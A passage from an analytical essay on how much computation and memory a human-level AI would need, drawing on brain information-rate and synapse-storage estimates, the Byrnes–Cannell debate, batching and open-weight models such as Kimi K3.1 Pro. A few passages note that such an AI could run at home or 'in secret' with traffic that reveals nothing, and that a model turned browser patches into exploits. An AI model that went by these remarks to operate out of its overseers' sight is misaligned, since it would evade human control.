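| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

Some of the higher figures are probably too high. The estimate for speech does not correct for much of the predictability of language, as Zheng and Meister acknowledge. *From "um" to "yeah"* (Bergey and DeDeo, 2024) used a language model to predict each word of recorded English conversations from the words before it, and found only 13 bits per second. That is an average for casual talk, and some stretches carry much more. The range for reading assumes that the eye takes in seven to nine letters every 200 to 250 milliseconds. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites 238 words per minute as a typical speed for non-fiction. At that speed, the calculation used for the typist gives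 about 20 bits per second.

At the low end, *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) estimates that cognitive control, which selects what reaches the conscious mind, has a capacity of 3 to 4 bits per second. "About 10" is therefore a round number for estimates that span roughly a factor of ten, but it is precise enough to compare with 10^9.

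### The outer brain and the inner brain

The figure of 10^9 bits per second comes from the eye. One cone, a light-sensing cell used for colour vision, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 gigabits per second. Dividing 10^9 by 10 gives 100 million, which Zheng and Meister call the sifting number.

The ratio compares what the cones could transmit with what the person uses, and it is smaller if measured from the optic nerve instead. Under strong stimulation, the nerve's million fibres would carry 100 megabits per second, at 50 spikes per second per fibre and 2 bits per spike. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate of about 10 megabits per second, scaled up from recordings of guinea pig cells. By either estimate, the optic nerve carries at least a million times as much information per second as a typist produces.

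Zheng and Meister explain the contrast by dividing the brain into an "outer" and an "inner" part. The outer brain handles fast signals from the senses and to the muscles, using millions of parallel channels. The inner brain receives the few bits that matter at the moment, combines them with goals and memories, and chooses what to do. It seems to do this for one task at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

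Zheng and Meister can explain why the outer brain needs so many neurons, but not why the inner brain does. In the outer brain, the primary visual cortex has about 10,000 modules, each of which analyses its own small patch of the image. In the inner brain, the prefrontal cortex, which is important for decisions, has about a billion neurons. Yet a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons reproduces many of the results of experiments in which monkeys make simple decisions about what they see, and fewer than 200,000 neurons are enough for everything a fruit fly does. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, but nobody knows why they can't.

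Zheng and Meister reject the idea that the brain needs so many neurons because each one is unreliable. A single fibre in the optic nerve can signal an event to within a millisecond, and a single neuron in a monkey's cortex can distinguish two images as precisely as the whole monkey does. They also find little evidence of redundancy, since even a small stroke in the visual cortex can blind a person in part of the visual field. This weakens the case that a program could save computation by removing redundancy, but it doesn't rule out other savings.

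Zheng and Meister suggest that the inner brain needs its neurons to switch between tasks. A driver looks from the road to the mirror to the speedometer, and each glance requires different information and different processing. Making tea involves 45 short subtasks. The prefrontal cortex might contain thousands of small modules for such tasks, but researchers could easily have missed these modules because they usually train animals to repeat one simple task. Zheng and Meister call this idea very speculative.

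### Movement and unnoticed perception

The measure leaves out most of what the body does. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of turning one face of a Rubik's cube. The choice of turn counts, but the grip, muscle coordination and corrections guided by touch do not. Jiang thinks this makes the low rate less surprising, because the brain has to choose a goal only a few times per second, and trained movement routines, reflexes and the mechanics of the hand and the cube do the rest.

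Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied to Zheng and Meister in a 2025 *Nature Neuroscience* comment, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept that the 10-bit-per-second limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. They argue that this control engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of the information a person processes. Sauerbrei had told The New York Times (2024) that the argument about conscious tasks was "pretty airtight", but that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate".

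Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, offers a number for posture. It divides the body into 14 groups of joints, allows each one 10 positions, and records them 10 times per second:

14 × log2(10) × 10 = 465 bits per second

The company has a commercial interest in the debate, because Zheng and Meister predict that even a brain implant with very many electrodes would let a person communicate at only about 10 bits per second. Its calculation assumes that every combination of joint positions is equally likely and that the choice made each tenth of a second is independent of the last. Joints move together and smoothly, so most of those bits are predictable, as are most of the five bits per key when a typist copies English. But people control many joints to within a degree, and describing the positions more finely would raise the figure.

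The information in unconscious movement could be much lower than such counts suggest. Zheng and Meister analysed measurements of a tethered fly that tried to turn as the scene around it rotated. Its turning force carried only 0.62 bits per second of information about the rotation, about a hundredth of what a single neuron in its visual system carried. But the measurement covered only one dimension of flight in an animal that couldn't move freely, so it is weak evidence of how much information a person uses to walk over rough ground.

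Perception that people can't report is harder to measure. Zheng and Meister consider it an illusion that we see a whole scene in sharp detail, as many people feel they do, because resolution falls steeply a few degrees from the centre of gaze and people look at whatever they want to see clearly. They are also sceptical of photographic memory. An artist famous for drawing whole cities after a helicopter flight would have taken in only about 4 bits per second even if, after 45 minutes in the air, he had correctly placed 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 possible styles. A 1970 report of a woman who could remember a pattern of 10,000 dots implies a rate nearer 100 bits per second, but no later study has supported it.

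Sights that people never notice might still change the brain. Zheng and Meister test this idea using an experiment in which other researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes. The kittens saw lines whose orientations spanned about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and their visual cortex partly rewired itself. Learning that restriction perfectly would take log2(180 ÷ 40), or about 2 bits. Zheng and Meister argue that other general features of natural images, such as the mix of colours, would add only a few bits each, because these features are much the same everywhere in the visual field.

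The kitten example shows that a visible change in the brain can reflect very little information, but other unnoticed learning may involve more. Someone learning to ride a bicycle corrects many small errors without being able to describe them, and none of these calculations includes what the brain keeps from that practice.

### Why a slow output doesn't imply a small computer

A rate of 10 bits per second doesn't imply that an AI could run on tiny hardware, even if it does intellectual work, for which deliberate thought matters more than posture. The rate depends on how many alternatives a system chooses among, and choosing well can take any amount of computation.

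The chess machine Deep Blue, which Moravec rated at 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, is a good counterexample. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves. If the machine took three minutes over a move:

- Information in one move: log2(35) = about 5 bits
- Work for one move: 3 × 10^12 × 180 = about 5 × 10^14 instructions
- Work per bit: about 10^14 instructions
- Output rate: 5 ÷ 180 = about 0.03 bits per second

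Deep Blue's output was more than 300 times slower than a typist's. A program that looked only one move ahead would do a tiny fraction of the work and lose, but it would also choose one move out of 35.

Image recognition takes far less computation per bit than Deep Blue's chess. EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP to assign a photograph to one of 1,000 categories. That choice carries about 10 bits, so the model uses about 10^8 FLOP per bit. At that ratio, a system that produced 10 bits per second would need 10^9 FLOP/s. At Deep Blue's ratio of 10^14 instructions per bit, it would need 10^15 instructions per second, which is roughly the peak speed of an H100 if an instruction counts as one FLOP. The same output rate could therefore require a millionth of an H100 or a whole one, and other tasks could fall outside that range.

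This may also explain part of the puzzle about the inner brain. The circuit of 2,000 neurons makes simple choices about what an animal sees. A mathematician's choice of the next step in a proof may also amount to only a few bits, but picking a good step could require searching through years of learned patterns. Considering each step could therefore take a lot of computation, even if the mathematician considers only one at a time.

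A better argument for small hardware is that an AI that reads and writes text could do without most of the outer brain, though this would save less than one might expect. About half of the human cortex serves the senses and movement, according to Xie and Alanwar, so leaving out all of that would roughly halve the cortex. The saving in neurons would be larger if Sauerbrei and Pruszynski are right that movement control engages most of the brain's neurons. But many of those are presumably granule cells in the cerebellum, which contribute less computation than their number suggests.

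### Text links and lifetime learning

The low rate does mean that an AI working at human speed could communicate over almost any connection. Ten characters per second is 80 bits per second, at 8 bits per character without compression. The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* puts the capacity of a dial-up line at up to about 50,000 bits per second. That is enough for about 600 fast typists. Someone could run such an AI at home and sell its written work without a special connection, and the amount of traffic wouldn't reveal it. Watching high-definition video would require about 5 million bits per second, which a typical American home connection can easily carry.

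An AI can act faster than a person. In matches between people and programs in the video game StarCraft, organisers have to limit the programs to a rate of action that a person can sustain. A text-based AI thinking a hundred times faster than a person would need far more computation, but it would still send only about 8,000 bits per second.

The rate also limits how much a person can deliberately learn. Zheng and Meister imagine someone who memorises information at 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years:

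10 bits per second × 3.2 × 10^9 seconds = 3.2 × 10^10 bits, or about 4 GB

The paper describes this as the pace of a champion at memorising cards, but the record in its table is 17.7 bits per second, which would give about 7 GB. Both figures are far above what anyone achieves. Taking in 10 bits per second for 16 hours a day over twenty years would give about half a gigabyte, and nobody studies that much or remembers everything.

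This limit applies to what people notice and can later recall. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a four-year-old's eyes have taken in about 10^15 bytes. If the brain keeps a hundred-thousandth of that without the child noticing, the total is 10 GB, more than a lifetime of deliberate memorising. The limit also doesn't measure how much computation learning takes. For example, a person can read the rules of chess in a few minutes and then spend years working out how to play well.

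## Stored knowledge, chip memory and memory speed

A computer has to keep an AI's knowledge in memory that its chips can read quickly, so the size of the computer depends partly on how much a human-level mind stores. Estimates of how much one human brain stores range from about 100 megabytes, which any phone can hold, to about 100 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 1,250 H100 GPUs. The low estimates come from testing what people remember, and the high ones come from measuring synapses.

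### What synapses could hold

If the brain stores what it learns in the strengths of its synapses, a synapse's capacity depends on how many different strengths it can reliably take. A synapse that could only be weak or strong would hold one bit, and one with 32 distinguishable strengths would hold five. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) estimated the number of strengths in the rat hippocampus by measuring synapse sizes, since stronger synapses are larger.

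Bartol and colleagues first had to find out how precisely the brain sets a synapse's size. An axon occasionally forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both receive the same spikes and belong to the same receiving neuron, so they should end up equally large if size depends on past activity. Any difference between them shows how imprecise the process is. Using electron microscope images of very thin slices, they found 17 usable pairs in three rats. The standard deviation within a typical pair was 8.3% of the pair's average size. When an axon's two synapses were on different dendrites, it was 39%.

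The largest synapses were about 60 times the size of the smallest, which gives:

- Ratio between one distinguishable size and the next: 1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015 = 1.17
- Number of distinguishable sizes: log(60) ÷ log(1.17) = 26
- Information per synapse: log2(26) = 4.7 bits

The factor of 1.015 spaces the sizes so that an ideal observer can tell neighbouring ones apart 69% of the time. A stricter standard of 76% lowers the result only to 4.5 bits. At 4.7 bits each, 10^14 synapses could hold 4.7 × 10^14 bits, or 59 terabytes.

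Other estimates are somewhat lower. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* used a different statistical method on data from several mammals and found 1.9 to 3.4 bits per synapse, or 24 to 43 terabytes for 10^14 synapses. Cannell, commenting on Ege Erdil's *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* (2023), thinks the larger synapses hold about 5 bits but the typical one holds less than 1, because many synapses rarely transmit. In an announcement by the Salk Institute (2024), Terrence Sejnowski, who worked on the 2015 study, said newer work showed that the brain can store ten times more than people had thought. He presumably meant ten times older assumptions, because ten times Bartol's figure would be 47 bits, which would require a synapse to have more than 100 trillion distinguishable sizes.

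The brain may also store information in which neurons it connects. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, separately counts the storage needed to record which neurons each synapse joins and the storage needed to record its size. Naming one neuron out of 86 billion takes 37 bits, almost eight times Bartol's figure for synaptic strength. The real choice is much narrower, because an axon can only connect to cells it passes.

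All these figures are upper limits on what the brain can use. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* notes that only an ideal observer who could inspect every synapse could recover all the information the synapses' states can encode. The brain has to retrieve memories through spikes, which synapses transmit unreliably. If a synapse responds to one spike in ten, averaging out the randomness to Bartol's precision takes about 1,300 spikes, or 22 minutes at one spike per second. A network that retrieves memories well may also leave much of its synapses' capacity unused, according to *Population sparseness determines strength of Hebbian plasticity for maximal memory lifetime*.

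### What people remember

In 1986 Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research (not the physicist Rolf Landauer) estimated how much information human memory holds by using memory tests rather than examining the brain. As Merkle explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988), Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and measured how much information came out. In the experiments he used, people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to music, words and nonsense syllables, then took a test minutes to days later.

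The tests could detect even vague memories. Suppose people who have read a passage get 75% of true-or-false questions about it right, while people who haven't read it get 50%. The readers' memory has supplied:

1 + 0.75 × log2(0.75) + 0.25 × log2(0.25) = 0.19 bits per question

Landauer divided the amount people remembered by the time they had spent studying, and found about 2 bits per second for every kind of material. Zheng and Meister think people take in information at five times that rate, and the difference seems reasonable, since people forget much of what they notice. Over 70 years without a break, 2 bits per second would come to 4.4 × 10^9 bits, or about half a gigabyte. Merkle gives the lifetime total as somewhat over 10^9 bits and considers it accurate only to within a factor of ten.

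Bartol's result implies almost 500,000 times as much storage as Landauer's estimate of 10^9 bits. But Bartol and colleagues measured how much synapses could hold, while Landauer measured how much people could show they had learned. Landauer made this distinction in the title of a later reply, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). His tests missed skills such as riding a bicycle, but these probably can't explain the whole gap. Even if people learned a thousand times as much as he estimated without noticing, Bartol's figure would still be almost 500 times as large.

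The rest of the gap must come from synapses that hold little information, duplicate what others hold, or do work other than storing knowledge. Byrnes's clearest example is the visual cortex, where each of many modules processes its own patch of the scene. If they all detect edges, each has to learn to do so separately, whereas an image recognition program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere.

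Merkle concluded in 1988 that a machine with human abilities might need little more hardware than was already available. That doesn't follow from Landauer's result, because the machine would also need whatever lets people use the facts they remember. But even the low estimate of 10^9 bits rules out some very small machines. Yudkowsky has suggested that a superintelligence could probably fit a human-level mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Byrnes replies that a 286 can use only 16 megabytes of memory, about an eighth of what 10^9 bits require, and is probably too slow to recompute what it can't store.

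### Byrnes's 10 gigabytes

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimates what the brain knows by comparing it with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 consists of 175 billion numbers, called parameters, which take up 700 gigabytes at four bytes each. Byrnes guesses that compression could reduce this to 100 gigabytes with little loss, and then calculates:

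- One person's knowledge of the kind GPT-3 has, such as vocabulary, celebrity gossip and insects: a hundredth of GPT-3's, or about 1 gigabyte
- The whole cortex, if that knowledge takes up a tenth of it: about 10 gigabytes

As a check, he calculates that someone who permanently stored 100 bits per second for 25 years would accumulate 10 gigabytes. That rate is 50 times Landauer's and seems to him too high, if anything.

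Both the hundredth and the tenth are guesses. A commenter objected that Byrnes was "essentially assuming the conclusion", because he took for granted that a 2022 language model already stored everything human-level language requires. Byrnes asked what the missing hundreds or thousands of gigabytes could contain. Programs could already recognise speech, outline objects in images and control robots fairly well, and he believed each would compress to less than a gigabyte. The commenter had no example but suggested the brain might store the results of a lot of preparatory work so that it can act quickly later.

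Byrnes corrected the estimate in June 2024, after a reader reminded him of people with exceptional memories. Kim Peek reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes thinks storing those books efficiently might take 3 gigabytes, but Peek possibly stored much more, since he also memorised phone books, which are hard to compress. Byrnes is now comfortable claiming only that a brain stores 100 gigabytes or less.

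The reports about Peek are weak evidence for such a large increase. Even at 45 bits per second, the top of Zheng and Meister's range for reading, absorbing 3 gigabytes would take 17 years of nonstop reading. So the books probably contained less information than that, or the reports are exaggerated. Besides, 3 gigabytes would fit within the original estimate. The better reason for using the higher figure is that the original estimate depended on two guesses.

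The correction changes how much hardware is needed. An RTX 4090 could hold 10 gigabytes and read it all in 10 milliseconds. At the same speed, 100 gigabytes would take 100 milliseconds, but it wouldn't fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. Five cards could hold it, and each would read its share in 20 milliseconds. Together they would draw 2.25 kilowatts at full power, about as much as an electric kettle.

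A single card might still be enough if the AI rarely uses most of its stored knowledge. Byrnes gives the example of someone who doesn't see why a painting should look familiar until a friend mentions a silly drawing from eighth grade. If the brain searched all its memories several times per second, it would have found the drawing without help. He concludes that most memories stay inactive until another thought triggers them. An AI that worked this way could keep active knowledge on the card and the rest in the PC's main memory, which can hold 100 gigabytes. Moving all 100 gigabytes to the card would take about three seconds, but retrieving one memory would take far less.

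The card also needs room for the AI's current thoughts. Byrnes expects these to take little space, because the cortex has only about 20 billion neurons and a program could store a little information about each. But one byte per neuron comes to 20 gigabytes, twice his original estimate for everything a person knows. Fitting the AI on a single card, as he proposes, therefore requires a program that doesn't track individual neurons.

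### Cannell's case for storing every synapse

Cannell accepts that the brain may store far less knowledge than its synapses could hold, but he thinks this has little to do with how much memory an efficient AI needs. He thinks a network that does little computation per thought has to be large, with many connections that are mostly idle, and that compressing it saves memory but adds computation.

Cannell illustrates this with neural networks that store three-dimensional scenes. Such a network is very compact, but the computer must use all of its numbers to calculate the colour of a single point. A lookup table of the same scene is far larger, but the computer reads only a few entries for each point. He thinks the brain resembles the table and a language model resembles the compact network.

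Graphics chips are badly suited to large, mostly idle networks. They reach their peak speeds when multiplying full grids of numbers, but at least nine in ten of the possible local connections in the cortex don't exist. Cannell calculates that filling the gaps with zeros and updating everything 100 times per second would take 10^17 FLOP/s. A program could instead process only the connections that receive spikes. If 10^14 spikes arrive per second and each requires reading one byte, the program would need 10^14 bytes per second of memory bandwidth, about as much as 100 RTX 4090s have combined.

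This hundred covers only the speed of the memory. A hundred cards hold 2.4 terabytes, or about a fifth of a bit for each of 10^14 synapses. Storing more than that takes many more chips:

| What the chips store | Memory | RTX 4090s | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's first estimate | 10 GB | 1 | 1 |
| Byrnes's corrected estimate | 100 GB | 5 | 2 |
| 10^14 synapses at 1 bit | 12.5 TB | 520 | 160 |
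| 10^14 synapses at 4.7 bits | 59 TB | 2,400 | 730 |
| 10^14 synapses at 1 byte | 100 TB | 4,200 | 1,250 |
| The same, with a 5-byte address for each synapse | 600 TB | 25,000 | 7,500 |

The last row assumes that the program stores the full address of every synapse's target. Most connections are local, so a more efficient format would use shorter addresses.

An engineer who designs AI chips made a similar calculation in a comment on Byrnes's essay. Storing 68 trillion synapses at one byte each would take about 960 data-centre chips, which might cost $50 million with the rest of the equipment. The engineer said AI companies could easily afford this. Cannell has separately argued that training an AGI would take about 1,000 graphics chips, also because of memory. A thousand H100s would draw 700 kilowatts, which is too much to run in a home.

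### Byrnes's answers

Byrnes replies that if the brain used extra synapses to save computation, it should need fewer operations per thought than GPT-3 does. He assumes that a thought lasts 0.3 seconds and corresponds to GPT-3 processing one word and updating its weights once. He estimates that GPT-3 needs 3 × 10^11 FLOP for this. If the whole cortex runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of it uses 3 × 10^12 FLOP per thought, ten times as much as GPT-3.

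Cannell estimates that GPT-3 uses about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per step and thinks the brain may run at only 10^13 FLOP/s. In that case, the brain's language areas would use less than GPT-3, at 3 × 10^11 FLOP per 0.3-second thought. This doesn't show that the brain is more efficient, because other reasonable estimates favor GPT-3, and nobody knows whether one step of GPT-3 accomplishes as much as 0.3 seconds of human thought.

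They also disagree about whether the comparison is fair. Cannell cites studies in which activity inside language models resembled activity in the brain's language areas, and concludes that the two do mostly the same computation. *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023), which draws on his work, also says that brains and deep learning systems share the core of intelligence. Byrnes thinks such studies would miss important differences. He argues that if the visual cortex worked exactly like an image recognition program that reuses its edge detectors, researchers who knew only about programs that don't reuse them would still find many similarities, and would wrongly conclude that the brain doesn't reuse them either.

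Byrnes also answers that a program needn't store a number for every synapse. A fact used in a thousand different calculations may need a thousand synapses in the brain, because each synapse both stores and computes. A chip can store the fact once and fetch it whenever it is needed. Groups of about ten neighbouring synapses might also work as one connection, and groups of about 100 neurons as one unit. The chip engineer objected that every part of a chip working in parallel needs its own copy of the program. That is true of the small, fast memory inside the chip's processing units, but the processing units can all load the program from a single copy in the card's main memory.

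In his 2024 update, Byrnes conceded part of Cannell's case, saying he had overlooked the difference between useful knowledge and spare capacity. A brain may need spare capacity to track many unlikely ideas in case evidence for one of them builds up. He guesses that this matters for fewer than 1% of arriving spikes, so an AI could do most of its thinking with a much smaller, compressed store. But the point made him take memory bandwidth more seriously as a possible obstacle.

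Whether a human-level AI needs one card or a thousand chips depends mainly on whether a program can replace the brain's 10^14 synapses with a much smaller set of numbers and use each one many times. An RTX 4090 can read about 10^12 bytes per second, so to do 10^14 FLOP/s it has to use each byte in about 100 operations. Cannell's network uses each byte about once. Byrnes's estimate also holds if he is right that good programming could reduce the computation a hundredfold, to 10^12 FLOP/s.

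The evidence for reuse is good only for vision. The visual cortex makes up about 18% of the cortex, and Byrnes admits he has no comparably tidy explanation for most of the rest. If a program needed no storage for the visual part but had to store every other synapse at one byte, it would still need about 80 terabytes, or the memory of about 1,000 H100s.

### Serving many copies at once

Companies with many users can keep their chips calculating for more of the time by batching, which means reading each parameter once and applying it to many requests together. A lone user can't do this, because the model has to finish each word before starting the next. In Erdil's example, 20 H100s running a model with 1.6 trillion one-byte parameters spend about 0.2% of the time calculating with one user and about 20% with 100 users.

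The gains eventually level off because the chips also have to read separate stored data for each user's conversation. According to *Von Neumann Refuses to Die*, Nvidia chips running common language-model workloads are still idle 70 to 80% of the time.

Batching gives large providers a cost advantage. Erdil estimates that a person running a large model alone might pay a thousand times as much as a customer of a big provider. If each customer uses the model for ten minutes a day, a provider needs at least 144,000 customers to keep 1,000 requests going at once.

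The advantage matters less to someone running an AI in secret, who mainly needs it to be fast enough. If the AI has 10 billion one-byte parameters and uses each once per step, an RTX 4090 gaming card can run 100 steps per second using about 1% of its arithmetic capacity. Batching would let the card run up to about 80 copies at once, provided their separate working memories fit in the remaining 14 gigabytes.

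Batching also explains how Cannell can expect an AI to need about one chip's worth of power and still say that a thousand chips are required. A thousand copies can share one stored set of synapses, so they average one chip each. But running even one copy takes nearly all the chips, because the full set of synapses has to be stored.

Two things make it harder for copies of a brain-like AI to share parameters. First, a synapse that receives one spike per second is active in only 1% of 10-millisecond steps, so only about ten of a thousand copies would use it in the same step. Second, copies can share parameters only while those parameters are identical. Byrnes thinks a real AGI must keep learning as it works, which would make the copies' parameters diverge. Each copy would then have to store at least its own changes.

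### Chips with memory beside the arithmetic

The brain doesn't need batching because its synapses store information and compute with it in the same place. Most computers store and process data on separate chips, and *Neuromorphic Computing*, from the University of Edinburgh, calls the overloaded connection between them the "von Neumann bottleneck". Researchers there are developing hardware that combines memory and computation. Cannell calculates that graphics chips around 2022 could do about 1,000 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte. On brain-like hardware, the ratio would be close to one.

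Such hardware would remove the limit on speed but wouldn't reduce the amount of memory needed. An AI with Byrnes's 10 gigabytes of knowledge could use a card's full arithmetic speed without reusing any numbers. Cannell's network would no longer need the combined bandwidth of 100 cards, but it would still need 100 terabytes of memory. A handful of solid-state drives can already store that much, but each reads only around 10 gigabytes per second, so reaching 10^14 bytes per second would take about 10,000 of them. The chip engineer suggested building the computation into the drives. If that worked, a network with as many synapses as a brain might fit in one cabinet, and running a single copy would be about as efficient, per copy, as running a thousand.

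Cannell wrote in 2023 that brain-like chips still seemed about a decade away, and that investors had wasted much money on startups that tried to avoid the bottleneck by putting more memory on an ordinary chip. Another commenter didn't expect an agreed technology for another decade, and thought mass production might take a decade more. One startup, Etched, was reported to be planning chips with a finished model built permanently into the circuits. The knowledge stored in such a chip couldn't be changed, and the design still relied on very large batches.

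## What current AI systems show about capability and hardware size

Nobody has yet built the brain-like machines that Byrnes and Cannell describe. Existing AI systems offer a more direct test of the argument's second step, which is that a machine with the right software needs no more computation than a brain to do the same intellectual work.

### The hardware that one copy needs

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition with every parameter it uses, or 2 FLOP per parameter. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and writes 50 tokens per second therefore needs:

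2 × 10^11 × 50 = 10^13 FLOP/s

That is the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain and a tenth of Byrnes's figure. But if the model has a trillion parameters in total, storing them at one byte each takes the memory of 13 H100s or 42 RTX 4090s.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the leading open-weight model in late 2026. "Open-weight" means that anyone can download the parameters and run the model. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them per token, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives its speed as 77 tokens per second, which takes 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s. An RTX 4090 can do ten times that at its peak. The parameters are a much bigger problem:

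| Bits per parameter | Memory | H100s | RTX 4090s | Full power of the H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 TB | 70 | 234 | 49 kW |
| 8 | 2.8 TB | 35 | 117 | 25 kW |
| 4 | 1.4 TB | 18 | 59 | 13 kW |

The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, labels the model as 8-bit. At that precision, the chips must read 104 GB for every token, or 8,000 GB per second. One copy of the model would then need:

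- a tenth of an RTX 4090 for its arithmetic
- 8 RTX 4090s to read its parameters fast enough
- 117 RTX 4090s to store them

These counts leave out the memory for the text the model is working on. K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, a July 2026 model. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports from the released files that in 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers, this memory stays the same size however long the text gets.

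The model stores far more parameters than it uses for each token because most of them belong to small networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few experts. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. This design uses more memory to save computation, as Cannell thinks the brain does, which gives his view some support. K3.1 Pro still has only about one parameter for every 36 synapses in the brain, assuming the brain has 10^14 synapses.

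A single RTX 4090 could run the model by reading the parameters for each token from a solid-state drive. At four bits per parameter, each token needs 52 GB of parameters, which take about five seconds to read at 10 GB per second. That is 400 times slower than usual, so work that normally takes a day would take more than a year. Keeping the most commonly used parameters on the card might roughly double the speed.

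### What this says about the brain as an upper limit

K3.1 Pro also writes much faster than a person. A fast typist produces about two words per second, or perhaps 2.7 tokens. At that pace the model would need 6 × 10^11 FLOP/s, which is less than the lowest brain estimate scaled up from Moravec's figure for the retina. Typing speed is a poor measure of thought, though, because many models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, while people do most of their thinking without writing anything.

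The second step of the argument holds, at least for arithmetic, for work that such a model does as well as a person. This doesn't show that it holds for everything else people do. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes points out that neurons and chips offer different basic operations, and that one may suit the algorithm behind human intelligence far better than the other. For example, he thinks the cerebellum, which has over half the brain's neurons, exists mainly to make up for how slowly neurons send signals, so a machine built from chips, which send signals faster, might not need one.

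### One copy and the hardware behind a result

In 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a person 12 hours. The length of task that closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, complete half the time has doubled every 5.5 months. If the trend continued, the length passed 40 hours, a normal working week, by December.

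The companies that make the strongest closed models don't publish the models' sizes, so outsiders can't repeat the per-token calculation for them. Even if they could, the hardware for one copy might be only a small part of what produced a result, because many copies may have run at once or one copy may have run for a long time.

Some cases with open-weight models give an idea of the effort:

- Moonshot gave K3 up to 24 hours to speed up programs for graphics chips, in a test with four tasks.
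- K3.1 Pro built a simulation of a walking human body with 402 muscle components. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that this took 167 missions and 420 independent reviews. At first the simulated person collapsed within seconds, and by the end it walked for 11.2 seconds.
- GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of publications by a research group that measures AI progress.

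Artificial Analysis reports that K3.1 Pro wrote 150 million tokens to complete the company's Intelligence Index, a set of ten tests. At 77 tokens per second, one copy would need about 22 days to write that much, and 540 copies could do it in an hour.

Batching would let those 540 copies share one stored set of parameters, so they would not need 540 times the hardware. Together they would do about 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s, a quarter of the peak speed of the 35 H100s that hold the model at 8 bits. Real speeds fall well short of the peak, and each copy needs its own working memory, but anyone who owns enough chips to run one copy of K3.1 Pro can probably run many at once. Sharing hardware this way also makes the service cheap. At $10 per million tokens, one copy writing without a break costs its user about $2.80 an hour.

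Someone with a single gaming card is in a weaker position. A small model might reproduce a large team's result by doing the same steps one at a time, but only if it has the abilities those steps require. A task that took a hundred copies one day would take a single copy at the same speed more than three months.

### How soon frontier abilities become downloadable

Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the most capable models of the day, typically by finding when the best closed model first scored as high as an open one does now. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for individual models in early December. Epoch AI uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a version of that index for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open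 models?* separates nine tests with public questions from eight with private ones.

| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of software tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
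| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The lag is about twice as long on private tests as on public ones. This may be because developers of open models tune them for well-known tests, or because the training data included public test questions. So the longer figures are probably a better guide to ordinary work.

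K3.1 Pro shows a similar contrast. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, it scored 65.7%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (58.2%) and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%). But in Agent Arena, a ranking based on more than 17,500 sessions with real users, it came only 13th overall, though first among open-weight models, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

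According to that article, a model that people can download can still be far too large to run at home. K3.1 Pro is downloadable, so Moonshot can no longer withdraw it or see what everyone does with it. But running it at a useful speed takes dozens of cards, even at four bits per parameter.

### How soon they fit on one card

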